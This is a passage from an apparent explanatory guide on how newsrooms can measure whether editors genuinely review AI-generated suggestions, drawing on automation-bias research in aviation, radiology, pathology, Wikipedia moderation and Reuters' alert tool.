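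Editors also deserve to know that the tests exist and what will happen to the results, though not which items are tests. The airport's screeners knew this, and their scores were still useful. Telling editors may make them more careful, so the catch rate may be higher than it would be if they didn't expect tests. Secret testing would avoid that problem until the first editor found out, and after that the desk would have good reason to distrust whoever ran it.

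Seeds also change the queue they measure. If the software makes one mistake per thousand suggestions, an editor who reviews 200 a day meets a real error about once a week. Adding two seeds a day would make errors eleven times as frequent, and people find things more easily when they come up often. Editors who see too many seeds could also start rejecting anything slightly odd because they assume it's a seed, which should show up as a higher false override rate.

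As in airport screening, an editor who catches a seeded error should learn at once that it was a test, then review the original suggestion, which may contain a mistake of its own. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see threats only in tests may assume a bag is safe once the system confirms that it contained no test threat.

A newsroom unwilling to do any of this can give editors a practice queue that isn't connected to the site. That removes the risk of publication, but it measures what editors can do when they know they are being tested, and rubber-stamping is mostly about what they do late on an ordinary workday.

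### Time, edits and opened sources

Other measures come from records of ordinary work. They take less work to collect, but they show only signs of checking, not whether the editor found the errors.

Time is the simplest. Even at 400 words a minute, which is fast, a 60-word summary takes nine seconds to read and the 500-word article behind it another 75. A newsroom can calculate a minimum for each item and count the approvals that fall below it:

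*shortest reading time in seconds = 60 × words the editor must read ÷ 400*

An editor who approves a summary in three seconds did not read it in that time, though there may be an innocent explanation, such as having edited the article that morning. A long approval time proves less, since four minutes may mean careful reading or a phone call. Editors who are reading also take longer over 120 words than over 40, so approval times that don't rise with length are a sign that they are only clicking.

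The best-known example comes from the American health insurer Cigna, whose software flagged claims when the treatment didn't match the diagnosis. According to internal records reviewed by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, the company's doctors used this system to deny more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said that doctors signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One doctor rejected 121,000 claims in two months, or about 3,000 per working day. That leaves less than ten seconds for each, even if the doctor did nothing else for eight hours a day. Counting decisions can therefore show that a real review was impossible, even when nobody has timed it.

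Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. Two members of its health plans have sued in California, and their complaint cites the failure to open files, according to The Hospitalist. The timings are strong evidence that nobody examined most of these claims individually, but they don't show how many of the denials were wrong.

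Editors' changes to the text tell a newsroom something as well:

*amount changed = (words deleted + words added) ÷ words in the suggestion*

The amount of editing can mislead in both directions. A good summary needs no changes, and an editor can rewrite half of a bad one for style while leaving the error in place. The correction to the swimming-pool summary, from "voted to close" to "voted to consult on closing", replaces only one word with three. The kind of edit therefore matters more than its size. A newsroom can sort a sample of edits into changes of fact, meaning and style, and should have two people sort it separately. Shanto and colleagues did this with their 690 rejected edits and reached substantial agreement.

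The third sign is whether the editor opened the source before deciding:

*source-opening rate = decisions made after opening the source ÷ all decisions*

The measure should count only the times an editor opens the article before approving the summary, because an editor who opens it afterward may not be checking the summary. A low rate is a serious warning if the tool is the only practical way to reach the source, but it means very little if editors often have the article open in another window. A high rate shows only that the source was on the screen, and editors who know about the measure can raise it just by clicking a link.

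### Blind re-review

Speed looks like a success to a manager who counts the hours AI saves. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, imagines two analysts who each receive an AI draft of a brief that would take 90 minutes by hand. One checks it against the source documents, fixes two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft and finishes in six. Lijo argues that the time saved means little until somebody audits the finished work without knowing how it was made, and counts the errors that got through. The two results can then be combined:

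*break-even cost of an error = minutes saved per item ÷ extra errors per item*

Suppose the careful editor in the invented example spends a minute on each suggestion and the random editor spends five seconds. Each day, the random editor saves about three hours and publishes 7.4 more errors. Skipping the check is worthwhile only if correcting an error and repairing the damage to the paper's reputation take less than about 25 minutes.

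In a *blind re-review*, a second editor checks a random sample of items without knowing what the first editor decided. Unlike seeding, this counts the software's real mistakes. If the second editor also goes through the overrides, the newsroom can estimate a catch rate:

*errors that got through ≈ (errors in the sample ÷ items in the sample) × all approved items*

*catch rate ≈ correct overrides ÷ (correct overrides + errors that got through)*

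After 20 working days, the careful editor in the invented example has approved 3,764 suggestions and overridden 236. Of the overridden suggestions, 160 were wrong. A colleague rereads 500 of the approved items and finds five errors, which implies that about 38 got through in total. The estimated catch rate is therefore 81%, with a 95% interval of roughly 65% to 91%. This estimate is about as precise as one based on 32 catches out of 40 seeds, but it required 736 rereadings: the 500 approved items and all 236 overridden ones.

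A sample with no errors can still be weak evidence that an editor is checking. If a newsroom samples *k* items and finds no errors, it can say with 95% confidence only that the error rate is at most 1 − 0.05^(1/k), a standard formula that Lijo applies to AI drafts. For 60 items, that limit is 4.9%. Published errors make up 5.0% of the random editor's approvals, so 60 clean items only just rule out an editor who isn't checking at all.

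The second editor will also miss things, and for some of the same reasons as the first. It helps if the second editor works from the article before seeing the software's version. In the teaching-video study, Dong and colleagues found that the AI's scores differed by an average of 0.55 points from the verdict of an adjudicator who had read the AI's comments, and by 0.85 points from the ratings of people who had not. The adjudicator may have judged better, but reading the AI's comments could have caused some of the closer agreement.

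### What logs can show without an experiment

When software flags items above a fixed score, ordinary logs can show how strongly people respond to the flag. TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker measured this for Wikipedia's moderators in *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness*.

A program called ORES gives each Wikipedia edit a score from 0 to 1, its estimate of the probability that the edit is damaging. Moderators who use a certain filter see a coloured mark next to edits whose scores pass a cutoff. Edits that score just above the cutoff are nearly the same as those just below it, except that they get the mark. If moderators undo many more of the marked edits than the unmarked ones near the cutoff, the mark is probably the reason. Statisticians call this comparison a *regression discontinuity design*.

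The researchers took edits within 0.03 of a cutoff on 23 language editions from January 2019 to March 2020. They counted an edit as reverted if somebody other than its author undid it within 48 hours. These are their estimates for English Wikipedia, which they describe as representative of the others:

| Flag | Reverted just below the cutoff | Reverted just above it |
|---|---|---|
| Maybe damaging | 5.5–5.8% | 16.8–17.7% |
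| Likely damaging | 24.3–25.8% | 46.1–48.7% |
| Very likely damaging | 72.1–73.5% | 79.5–81% |

At the lowest cutoff, the mark tripled the chance that somebody would revert the edit. (The result at the highest cutoff is less trustworthy, because bots on some editions automatically revert edits that pass it.) If the extra reverts were deserved, moderators were making errors of omission, missing about two-thirds of the bad edits just below the lowest cutoff because no mark appeared.

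But the jump could mean either that moderators used the marks to decide where to look and then judged each edit for themselves, or that they undid marked edits because of the mark. If they were obeying the marks blindly, more of their reverts should have been mistaken and then undone by other people. For edits by unregistered users, the share of reverts that a third person undid fell slightly at the middle cutoff, from 3.08% to 2.81%. For registered users without a profile page, the researchers detected no change. This is mild evidence that moderators were checking the edits, though the third person may have seen the same mark, and no one rechecks most reverts.

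Moderators also responded differently to the same mark depending on who had made the edit. At the lowest cutoff, the mark raised the revert rate from 5.6% to 18.1% for registered users without a profile page, but only from 4% to 7.4% for those with one. Moderators were therefore considering something besides the mark, although it may have been the user's standing rather than the quality of the edit.

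A newsroom could run the same comparison on a detector that flags suspected AI-written copy, provided it also logs the scores of unflagged pieces and editors can't see the scores. It would need roughly 130 pieces on each side of the cutoff to have a good chance of detecting a jump as large as the one at Wikipedia's lowest cutoff. A local paper that receives three borderline pieces a week would need more than a year and a half to collect that many, and the supplier would probably have changed the detector by then.

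## Why reviewers accept wrong suggestions

A test with seeded errors can show that an editor misses half of the wrong headlines, but it doesn't explain why. The editor may never have looked at the story, or may have read it and trusted the software's suggestion over their own judgment. Researchers have tested several explanations, mostly on students, paid online participants and radiologists.

### Following the aid instead of looking

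Research on automation bias began in aviation. In an early experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared people who did a simulated flying task with and without a computer aid (*Does automation bias decision-making?*, 1999). Skitka gave the details in *Automation*, her final report to NASA on the project.

Eighty undergraduates each used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while they watched four gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers told this group that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right.

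Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of the six unannounced events, and students with it missed 2.44. (Skitka later puts the aided group's success rate on these events at 65%, which would mean about 2.1 misses, still far more than 0.18.) The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the gauges or the map contradicted every one, and only one student followed none of them.

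On average, these students underestimated the aid's reliability, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it actually announced 94%. But those who made more errors were more likely to agree that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and the map.

The students might have looked at the gauges and discounted them, or they might not have looked. To find out, Skitka gave another 200 students written scenarios about a plane, a car or a nuclear plant in which a computer and the gauges disagreed. Each scenario stated both readings and how often each source was right. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), the averages were 0.01, −0.01 and 0.04. These students had no general preference for the computer when they were given both readings, so Skitka concluded that the students in the flying task had probably failed to check the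 gauges. This evidence is indirect, since reading a scenario is much easier than reading a gauge while steering, but it fits the situation of an editor who has a summary on the screen and the article one click away.

In two of the scenarios, the students also leaned towards whichever source indicated that they should act. At the nuclear plant, the average was 0.36 when the computer recommended a shutdown and −0.38 when the gauges indicated one. If editors share this preference, they will accept a mistaken warning on a story more readily than a mistaken all-clear.

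### Anchoring

An editor who opens the source can still accept a wrong suggestion, because the suggestion can change what the editor sees in the source. *Anchoring* is the tendency to rely too heavily on a first suggestion when forming one's own estimate.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, and for each one they saw a rating they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten ratings they saw were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

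| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

All of the radiologists had the mammogram in front of them, so failing to open the source doesn't explain their errors. The gap between the columns overstates the harm done by wrong suggestions, because right suggestions presumably helped some radiologists reach a correct rating they would otherwise have missed. The figures don't include ratings made without any suggestion for comparison.

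*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compares how nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI, which wrongly marked harmless features of the blood vessels on some of them. The inexperienced readers rated those scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 with it. The moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and the very experienced readers stayed at 19. Each group had only three readers, so this is weak evidence that experts are immune, and the very experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment clearly weren't.

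Some reviewers disagree with a suggestion but follow it anyway. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists saw wrong AI estimates of a patient's risk. In 19.4% of the cases where they classified the image correctly, they still changed their recommendation for the patient to match the AI's mistake. Similarly, an editor might think a story is minor but leave it at the top of the page because the algorithm put it there. More training in news judgement wouldn't help that editor much.

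### Fluent answers

A wrong AI summary usually reads as smoothly as a right one, so nothing in the prose prompts an editor to slow down. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term *cognitive surrender* for adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny. They tested the idea in three experiments with 1,372 people recruited through a university laboratory and online.

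Participants answered seven questions, each with a tempting wrong answer. The best-known question of this type asks what a ball costs if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people think of ten cents, but the answer is five. Some participants could consult a chatbot on any question. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation either way.

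In the first experiment, 121 people worked without the chatbot and got 45.8% of the questions right. Another 238 people had access to it and got 71.0% right on the questions where it was set to give the correct answer, and 31.5% where it was set to give the wrong one. They consulted it on just over half of the questions. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. They were also more confident than the people without it (77 versus 65 on a 100-point scale), although about half of its answers were wrong.

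The 79.8% figure overstates how persuasive the chatbot was, because many people would have given the same wrong answers without it. The drop in correct answers, from 45.8% unaided to 31.5%, is a better measure of the harm, and it is still substantial.

Another experiment, with 450 people online, offered half of them 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and told them immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the other group. They also followed more of its right answers, 92.2% against 87.6%. Many people could therefore tell good answers from bad ones when they had a reason to try, but even then they accepted most of the bad ones. Shaw and Nave changed pay and feedback together, so it isn't clear which of the two helped. (The remaining experiment tested a time limit.)

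None of this proves that fluency was the cause, because the chatbot was never compared with a less fluent version. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent, assured language makes automation bias more likely, but its search found no study that had tested this directly. Fluency isn't necessary for automation bias, since Skitka's students followed about two-thirds of the wrong instructions from an aid that only displayed prompts about gauges and map points.

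Ibrahim Shehu, editor-in-chief of the Media Trust Group in Nigeria, told the Reuters Institute that many young people in his newsroom "are not thinking a lot" and that everybody wants to use AI to get things done quickly. This is one manager's impression, and he was mainly worried about creativity, so it is weak evidence of how carefully his staff review AI text.

### The effort of correcting, and attitudes to AI

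In many systems, an editor can approve a headline with one click but has to write a new one to replace it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) tested whether this kind of extra work changes what reviewers accept. They recruited 2,784 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid study participants.

Each participant checked ten greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. (The researchers had actually prepared them by hand.) The original table appeared on the same screen, with the rules for choosing the right number. The researchers scored only the last seven figures, four of which were wrong. They varied three features of the task at random:

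| What differed between participants | What happened |
|---|---|
| Whether they had to type the correct value after rejecting a figure | Those who had to type rejected fewer wrong figures and fewer correct ones |
| Whether the first three figures were all correct or all wrong | No meaningful difference |
| Whether the most accurate 10% would earn a bonus of £0.75 | No meaningful difference |

The typing requirement made people more reluctant to reject anything, though it didn't make them less accurate overall. They handled 68% of the figures correctly with it and 66% without it, and the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics. That reluctance is usually bad for a newsroom, because publishing a false headline does more damage than losing a good one.

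The bonus may have failed because it was small and few people could win it, or because participants were already doing their best. Shaw and Nave's participants improved when money was at stake, but they also got feedback after every answer, which Beck and colleagues did not include with their bonus.

Attitudes mattered more than anything the researchers varied. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants completed a survey about AI and automation. The more sceptical participants caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. Attitude predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. But the researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so something else about the sceptics may explain part of their success.

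A newsroom shouldn't rush to staff its review desk with sceptics, because the experiment's task favoured them. Four of the seven figures were wrong, so rejecting many suggestions worked well. Suppose a sceptical editor rejects 75% of wrong suggestions and 25% of sound ones, while an enthusiastic colleague rejects 65% and 15%. With the experiment's mix, the sceptic would handle 75% of suggestions correctly and the enthusiast about 74%. In a queue of 200 suggestions with ten wrong ones, the sceptic would handle 150 correctly and the enthusiast 168. The sceptic would catch one more wrong suggestion but wrongly reject 19 more sound ones.

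Participants also missed errors because they didn't understand them. They rejected 82% of the figures that were mistyped or invented and about 77% of those from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of those with errors that took an understanding of the rules to spot. Only 21% of participants accepted one correct figure that looked wrong to anyone who didn't know two ways of accounting for emissions from electricity. An editor who doesn't know the difference between being charged and being convicted will miss a wrong verb in a court summary however carefully they read.

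The reviewers also didn't rush the figures they got wrong. They spent an average of 55 seconds on them, the same as on the figures they judged correctly, so approval times are not much use for telling a good reviewer from a confused one.

### Rare errors

As a tool improves, its mistakes become rarer, and people are worse at finding things that rarely appear. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*. Wolfe and colleagues first demonstrated it in experiments where people searched pictures for a target. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed the target 7% of the time when it was in half of the pictures and 30% of the time when it was in 1% of them.

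Wolfe was interested in the effect because of jobs like cancer screening. In North America, only three or four of every 1,000 women screened are likely to have breast cancer, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. Older research had already found that people miss rare signals, but those signals appeared only briefly. A mammogram, like a summary in an editor's queue, stays in view until the reviewer moves on.

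Professionals are also subject to this effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in trained radiologists and airport screeners, and others that found drivers less likely to notice road hazards when they were rare.

There are two main explanations for why people miss rare targets. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, a meta-analysis of 62 comparisons from 29 publications, explain that people mostly remain as good at distinguishing targets from everything else but demand more evidence before they report one. They therefore miss more targets but also raise fewer false alarms. They may also give up searching sooner. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 members of the public search for targets that appeared either 10%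 or 50% of the time, and concluded that people missed the rare ones mainly because their minds had wandered. An editor could similarly notice an odd phrase but let it pass because the software is nearly always right, or not take in the phrase at all.

The effect may be weaker on a news desk, because it depends partly on feedback, and editors seldom learn whether each approval was right. People who learn after every picture whether they were right are told repeatedly that nothing was there, and they come to expect nothing. Caruso and colleagues describe an experiment on identifying abnormal blood cells in which both novices and experts became more reluctant to report rare targets when they got feedback, but not when they got none. But an editor who approves summaries for six months without a complaint may also come to expect no errors.

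Suppose, for the sake of the arithmetic, that editors missed errors at the same rates as the people in Wolfe's experiments:

| Share of suggestions that are wrong | Wrong ones per 1,000 | Missed by reviewers | Published errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 7% | 35 |
| 1% | 10 | 30% | 3 |

Better software still means fewer published errors, but they have fallen by a factor of only about 12, while the software's mistakes have fallen by a factor of 50. If a newsroom measured a 93% catch rate in an early trial, when the software was bad, and assumed that rate would last, it would expect fewer than one published error per 1,000 suggestions but get three. The real rates for editors are unknown, since checking a sentence is a different task from finding an object in a picture. Even so, it would be unwise to rely on a catch rate measured when the software was much worse.

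### When following is reasonable

People also make the opposite mistake of rejecting good suggestions. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey showed in 2015 that people who see an algorithm make a mistake become less willing to use it, even when it does better than humans overall. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, warns about this *algorithm aversion* alongside automation bias. In journalism, Sannuta Raghu, head of AI product at the Indian news site Scroll, told the Reuters Institute that staff go over AI-assisted work with a "fine-tooth comb", including work they would otherwise have been comfortable publishing.

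Seeing errors doesn't always make people warier, though. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, participants whose first three figures were wrong treated the rest much as everyone else did. They may have arrived with views about AI too firm for three examples to change, or they may have judged each figure afresh.

Following a good system can also be the right policy. Skitka's students got an average of 88.67 of the 100 events right with the aid, compared with 83.68 without it. The aid caused some errors but prevented more. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a statistically superior system can be the best choice. Their participants had some excuse for accepting the chatbot's wrong answers, since anyone who had used a chatbot before might reasonably expect it to solve a short puzzle, and the instructions that made it fail were hidden.

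An editor who approves a suggestion without checking it isn't necessarily biased. Suppose an audit of 1,000 AI-written weather summaries found two minor errors. Checking each summary for a minute would take more than eight hours per error found, so an editor who skips most of those checks is being sensible. But if the same editor approves an unread summary of a murder trial because the weather summaries have been so good, that is bias, since their record is for a different kind of text and a mistake would do far more harm. Trust is reasonable when it rests on evidence about the same kind of suggestion and the harm from an error is small enough to justify the risk.

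A reasonable editor also changes course when the evidence contradicts the suggestion. By this standard Skitka's students did badly, since they knew that the gauges were always right and had them on the same screen. (They were also busy steering, so looking wasn't free.)

Comparing the catch rate with the false override rate helps show whether people do this. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, participants who got neither pay nor feedback rejected 20.0% of the chatbot's wrong answers and about 12% of its right ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Those with both pay and feedback rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers and about 8% of the right ones. A small gap between the two rates doesn't prove bias, because checking may not have been worth the time, but it does mean that the editor's approval adds little protection.

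In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents were asked why they revised their readings of mammograms after seeing an AI system's output. Some changed a rating because the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, and a similar number because they trusted it more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, trust was the main reason. An editor who rereads a paragraph because of a flag and then agrees with it has used the software well, while one who only feels surer after seeing the flag has gained nothing but confidence.

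### How far this applies to journalists

Few experiments have put journalists in this position. In one, a team including Sohrawardi, Hickerson, Wu and Wright had 24 US journalists act out breaking-news stories that depended on whether a video was genuine, according to the University of Mississippi's *Researchers Study How Deepfake Detection Tools Influence Journalists* (2024). The journalists chose how to verify each video and could use DeFake, a deepfake detector the researchers had built for the press. A wrong result from such a tool can lead a newsroom to air a fake or drop real footage.

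The journalists were generally diligent about verification but sometimes relied too heavily on the detector's results. This is evidence that professional habits of doubt don't prevent automation bias. The study can't establish how common the problem is, because it was a role-play with a small group and wasn't designed to measure how often reviewers catch errors. Judging a video is also harder than checking a summary, since there may be no original to compare it with. The researchers have since repeated the exercise with journalists in Bangladesh.

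The evidence for most of the other explanations comes from people unlike editors. Editors know their subject better than a student knows a flight simulator, and they have a reputation to lose, so they may well check more. But the experiments were short, so boredom had far less time to set in than it does over a shift or a year of shifts. Skitka's experiment lasted little more than an hour, Beck and colleagues' participants checked ten figures, and Shaw and Nave's answered seven questions.

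The software in these experiments was also wrong unusually often. The aid in the flying task failed on 12% of events, and 30% of the later mammogram suggestions, about half of the chatbot's answers and 57% of the scored greenhouse gas figures were wrong. Few newsrooms would keep a headline tool with any of those error rates, so editors probably encounter errors less often. If rarity makes editors miss more, as it does radiologists, they could miss a larger share of errors than these participants did, despite knowing more.

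Failing to check the source is probably the problem most likely to occur among editors too, because it requires only a source that takes effort to open and an editor with something else to do. Anchoring has affected trained specialists doing their normal kind of work, so editors are unlikely to be immune. The finding about sceptics is less certain to apply to editors, since it comes from a single task in which most suggestions were wrong.

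Experience helped in both radiology experiments, but those radiologists were reading the kind of image they knew. A sports editor with 20 years' experience who has to approve a summary of a pension reform may review more like the inexperienced radiologists.

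## What deadlines and volume do to the check

An editor who knows the subject and wants to catch mistakes still needs time to open the article. Three pressures can take that time away, and people often treat them as one.

A *time limit* gives the editor, say, ten seconds for each suggestion. A *long queue* sets no limit on any single suggestion, but the editor must finish, say, 200 of them by six o'clock, so spending four minutes on one summary leaves less time for the rest. Under *competition*, the editor can take as long as the check requires, but a rival may publish first. Most experiments use a time limit because a timer is easy to put on a screen, but most editors face a queue or a rival.

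### The pathology experiment

The closest experiment on professionals comes from medicine, and *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of it. The researchers recruited 28 people who routinely work with tissue samples: 25 pathologists, two trainees and one non-physician staff member. Fifteen had more than 15 years' experience.

Each participant looked at 20 images of tissue and estimated what percentage of the cells were tumour cells. Pathologists usually do this by eye because counting takes too long, and a bad estimate can make a later genetic test misleading. At least two weeks later, the participants estimated the same images again with a real AI system's estimate on the screen, which gave 560 AI-assisted estimates. The system was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the others.

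In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. These images blurred after 7.5 seconds, but participants could still answer after the countdown ended.

The researchers counted a case as automation bias if the AI was wrong and a person who had answered correctly alone then answered incorrectly when using it. An answer was correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum share of tumour cells for one type of DNA test.

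| | No countdown | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers that became wrong after wrong advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those cases | 19.4 points | 27.8 points |
| Average error in all estimates with AI | 11.7 points | 12.2 points |
| Average error in all estimates without AI | 13.6 points | 15.3 points |
| Reliance on the AI's estimate (0 = ignored, 1 = adopted) | 0.48 | 0.54 |

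Automation bias was equally common with and without the countdown, with 19 cases in 280 estimates each. This doesn't prove that countdowns are harmless, because a true difference of about four percentage points could have gone unnoticed in a sample this size. People did rely more on the AI's estimate under the countdown, and that increase is unlikely to be chance. When automation bias occurred, the errors were also eight points larger under the countdown, but with so few cases and such a wide spread, that gap could easily be luck.

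The overall rate of 7% (38 of 560) is a share of all AI-assisted estimates, including those where the AI was right and couldn't have misled anybody, so it can't be compared with the share of wrong suggestions that an editor lets through. Nobody repeated the task without AI, so some of the 38 answers might have changed anyway. After the AI's advice, more answers went from right to wrong (38) than from wrong to right (29), even though the advice reduced the average error.

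Relying more on the software under a countdown can be reasonable. Hurrying made the estimates worse without AI, and a pathologist with a less reliable estimate has good reason to give more weight to a second one. But it is also risky, because people shifted towards the AI's estimate even when it was worse than their own.

Three papers describe this experiment, and they count as one study. In all three, 31 people started, 28 finished, and the final group had the same mix of jobs. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) reports the 38 cases, and the 2026 paper extends that analysis to anchoring. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) uses the same design to study a different bias. It adds the finding that people gave extra weight to wrong AI estimates that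 resembled their own wrong estimates, and that the countdown seemed to weaken this tendency.

The pathologists had all their evidence on the screen. An editor reading at a fast 400 words a minute would get through about 67 words in ten seconds, enough for a short summary but not for the article behind it. So a ten-second limit would probably do more damage on a news desk than it did in the study. But Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that pathologists don't normally work against a countdown. Their time pressure comes from the number of specimens waiting.

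### When a timer makes people follow the software

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) found a clearer effect, though in a more artificial task. Paid online participants in the United States chose medicines for sick aliens by applying a set of logical rules. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time.

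In the main experiment, 316 people spent 20 minutes choosing medicines for aliens. Some had a timer that recommended 60 seconds per alien, though they could take longer, and the others had no timer. Participants got a full mark for choosing the best medicine and half a mark for the second-best.

| | Time per alien | Average score | Poor advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no timer | 86 seconds | 66% | – |
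| No AI, timer | 44 seconds | 51% | – |
| AI advice shown at once, no timer | 76 seconds | 77% | 41% |
| AI advice shown at once, timer | 41 seconds | 74% | 59% |
| Own answer first, then AI advice, no timer | 79 seconds | 79% | 36% |
| Own answer first, then AI advice, timer | 55 seconds | 76% | 44% |

When people had the advice from the start, the timer raised the share of poor advice they followed from 41% to 59%. Their scores hardly fell, because most of the advice was good and following it saved time. When people worked without AI, the timer lowered scores by 15 points. A manager who looked only at speed and average quality would therefore have been pleased with how the timer affected people using AI.

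An earlier experiment with 159 people found no significant increase (51% without the timer, 56% with it). Each person alternated between five-minute blocks with and without a timer, and those who had already worked with the timer stayed fast after it was removed. Some of that speed may come from practice. If it is habit, an editor who learns to approve headlines in four seconds on election night may still do so when the news is slow.

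Other experiments have found the opposite effect. Swaroop and colleagues describe one by Cao and colleagues, who varied the time for looking at a problem separately from the time for reconsidering an answer. Having less time to look before their first answer didn't consistently make people rely more on the AI, but having less time to reconsider after seeing its advice usually made them rely on it less. According to Rosbach and colleagues, Rice and colleagues found in 2008 that people relied more on automation under time limits, while Rieger and Manzey found in 2022 that they relied on it less when time was critical.

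Whether people form their own answer before seeing the software's probably explains part of this disagreement. Hurrying leaves people who already have an answer less time to change it, but it leaves people who see the software's answer first less time to find out what is wrong with it. An editor who sees a suggested headline before thinking of one is in the second group.

But the problem also occurs without a time limit. In one experiment, Shaw and Nave added a time limit to their chatbot puzzles. A correct chatbot made up for some of the accuracy people lost by hurrying, but a faulty one lowered their accuracy with or without the limit. Removing a deadline therefore won't fix a review that was already poor.

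### Approving news alerts in seconds

News agencies work under conditions closest to those of a timed laboratory experiment. Reuters sells financial news to traders, who could lose significant sums if a report of a central bank's decision is even 30 seconds late, according to Bucy and Jalalian Ebrahimi. "Reuters does want to be faster – that's our business model," said Sabine Wollrab, its bureau chief for Germany, Austria and Switzerland, in WAN-IFRA's *From call centres to newsroom tools* (2025).

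Reuters' Fact Genie tool scans company press releases and suggests alerts, the very short items that reach clients before a full story. Chris Peters, the agency's speed editor, described how it works to Gupta (2025), in *From lab to newsroom*. Reuters aims to publish the main alerts within 30 seconds of receiving a press release. Fact Genie scans the document in under five seconds, a journalist checks the suggestions and decides whether to publish, and the first alert often goes out within six seconds.

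If the scan took nearly five of those six seconds, the journalist would have little more than one left. That is probably an extreme case, since a colleague of Peters said in the same conversation that the model took ten seconds to generate alerts. Even with all six seconds, an editor could read only about 40 words.

The most useful safeguard therefore reduces what the journalist has to read. In Reuters' *AI and the Future of News*, Jane Barrett, the agency's head of AI strategy, explained that the tool highlights the passages of the press release that matter so that journalists can check quickly. Suppose the tool suggests an alert that a company has cut its profit forecast to $2 billion. If it highlights the right sentence, a journalist who knows the company can confirm the verb and the figure in a few seconds.

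The highlight doesn't show what the tool missed. If page four explains that the new forecast leaves out a division the company has just sold, the alert is accurate but misleading, and nobody will notice that in six seconds. According to Tobitt (2026), in *News agency bosses at Reuters and PA explain differing 'red line'*, Alessandra Galloni, the agency's editor-in-chief, said humans are kept in the loop because the AI "has real trouble prioritising" and lacks news judgment. Editors can apply that judgment to the next alert or the full story, but hardly to the first alert.

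Fact Genie handles about 100,000 press releases a day, and Reuters uses AI to discard those without news value before the rest reach the model that writes the alerts. Journalists can't overrule a decision to discard a release because they never see it.

Reuters does have other protections. Galloni said that a person makes sure everything from the tool is correct before it goes out. Ten senior journalists tried Fact Genie on live news before others got it, and the technical staff monitor the accuracy of their models daily. Traders also notice wrong figures almost at once, as Bucy and Jalalian Ebrahimi point out, while an error in political or investigative reporting may take months to surface. A publisher that copied the six-second approval for political news would not get that quick feedback.

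All of these descriptions come from Reuters staff or public documents, and none includes a catch rate. Gupta reports that 250 to 300 journalists publish about 100,000 business alerts a month. Even if software published none of them on its own, each journalist would handle an average of only 16 to 19 per working day. Company results arrive in bunches, so some hours must be much busier, but on average the pressure comes from the need to publish quickly rather than from the number of alerts.

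The text to check is also getting longer. Fact Genie now helps write "urgents", which are stories of up to three paragraphs. Galloni said in a lecture carried by Talking Biz News that Reuters can draft the first paragraph in under a minute. A paragraph might contain four or five claims, while an alert has one.

### What it costs to publish second

Unlike a timer, competition leaves a newsroom some choice in how to respond. PA Media, a British agency, also competes on speed, but it doesn't use AI to generate the stories on its newswire. Jack Lefley, its editor-in-chief, called doing so "just a red line". PA's main customers are publishers and broadcasters, so a few seconds probably matter less to it than to Reuters.

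Suppose one suggested alert in 200 is wrong, and an extra 20 seconds of checking would catch four out of five of those errors. The extra check would then prevent one false alert for every 250 suggested, but delay all 250 by 20 seconds. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a false alert does. If it says that a bank has failed, the delay is worth accepting. If it gets a minor company's dividend wrong by a cent and a correction follows within the minute, many traders might prefer the speed.

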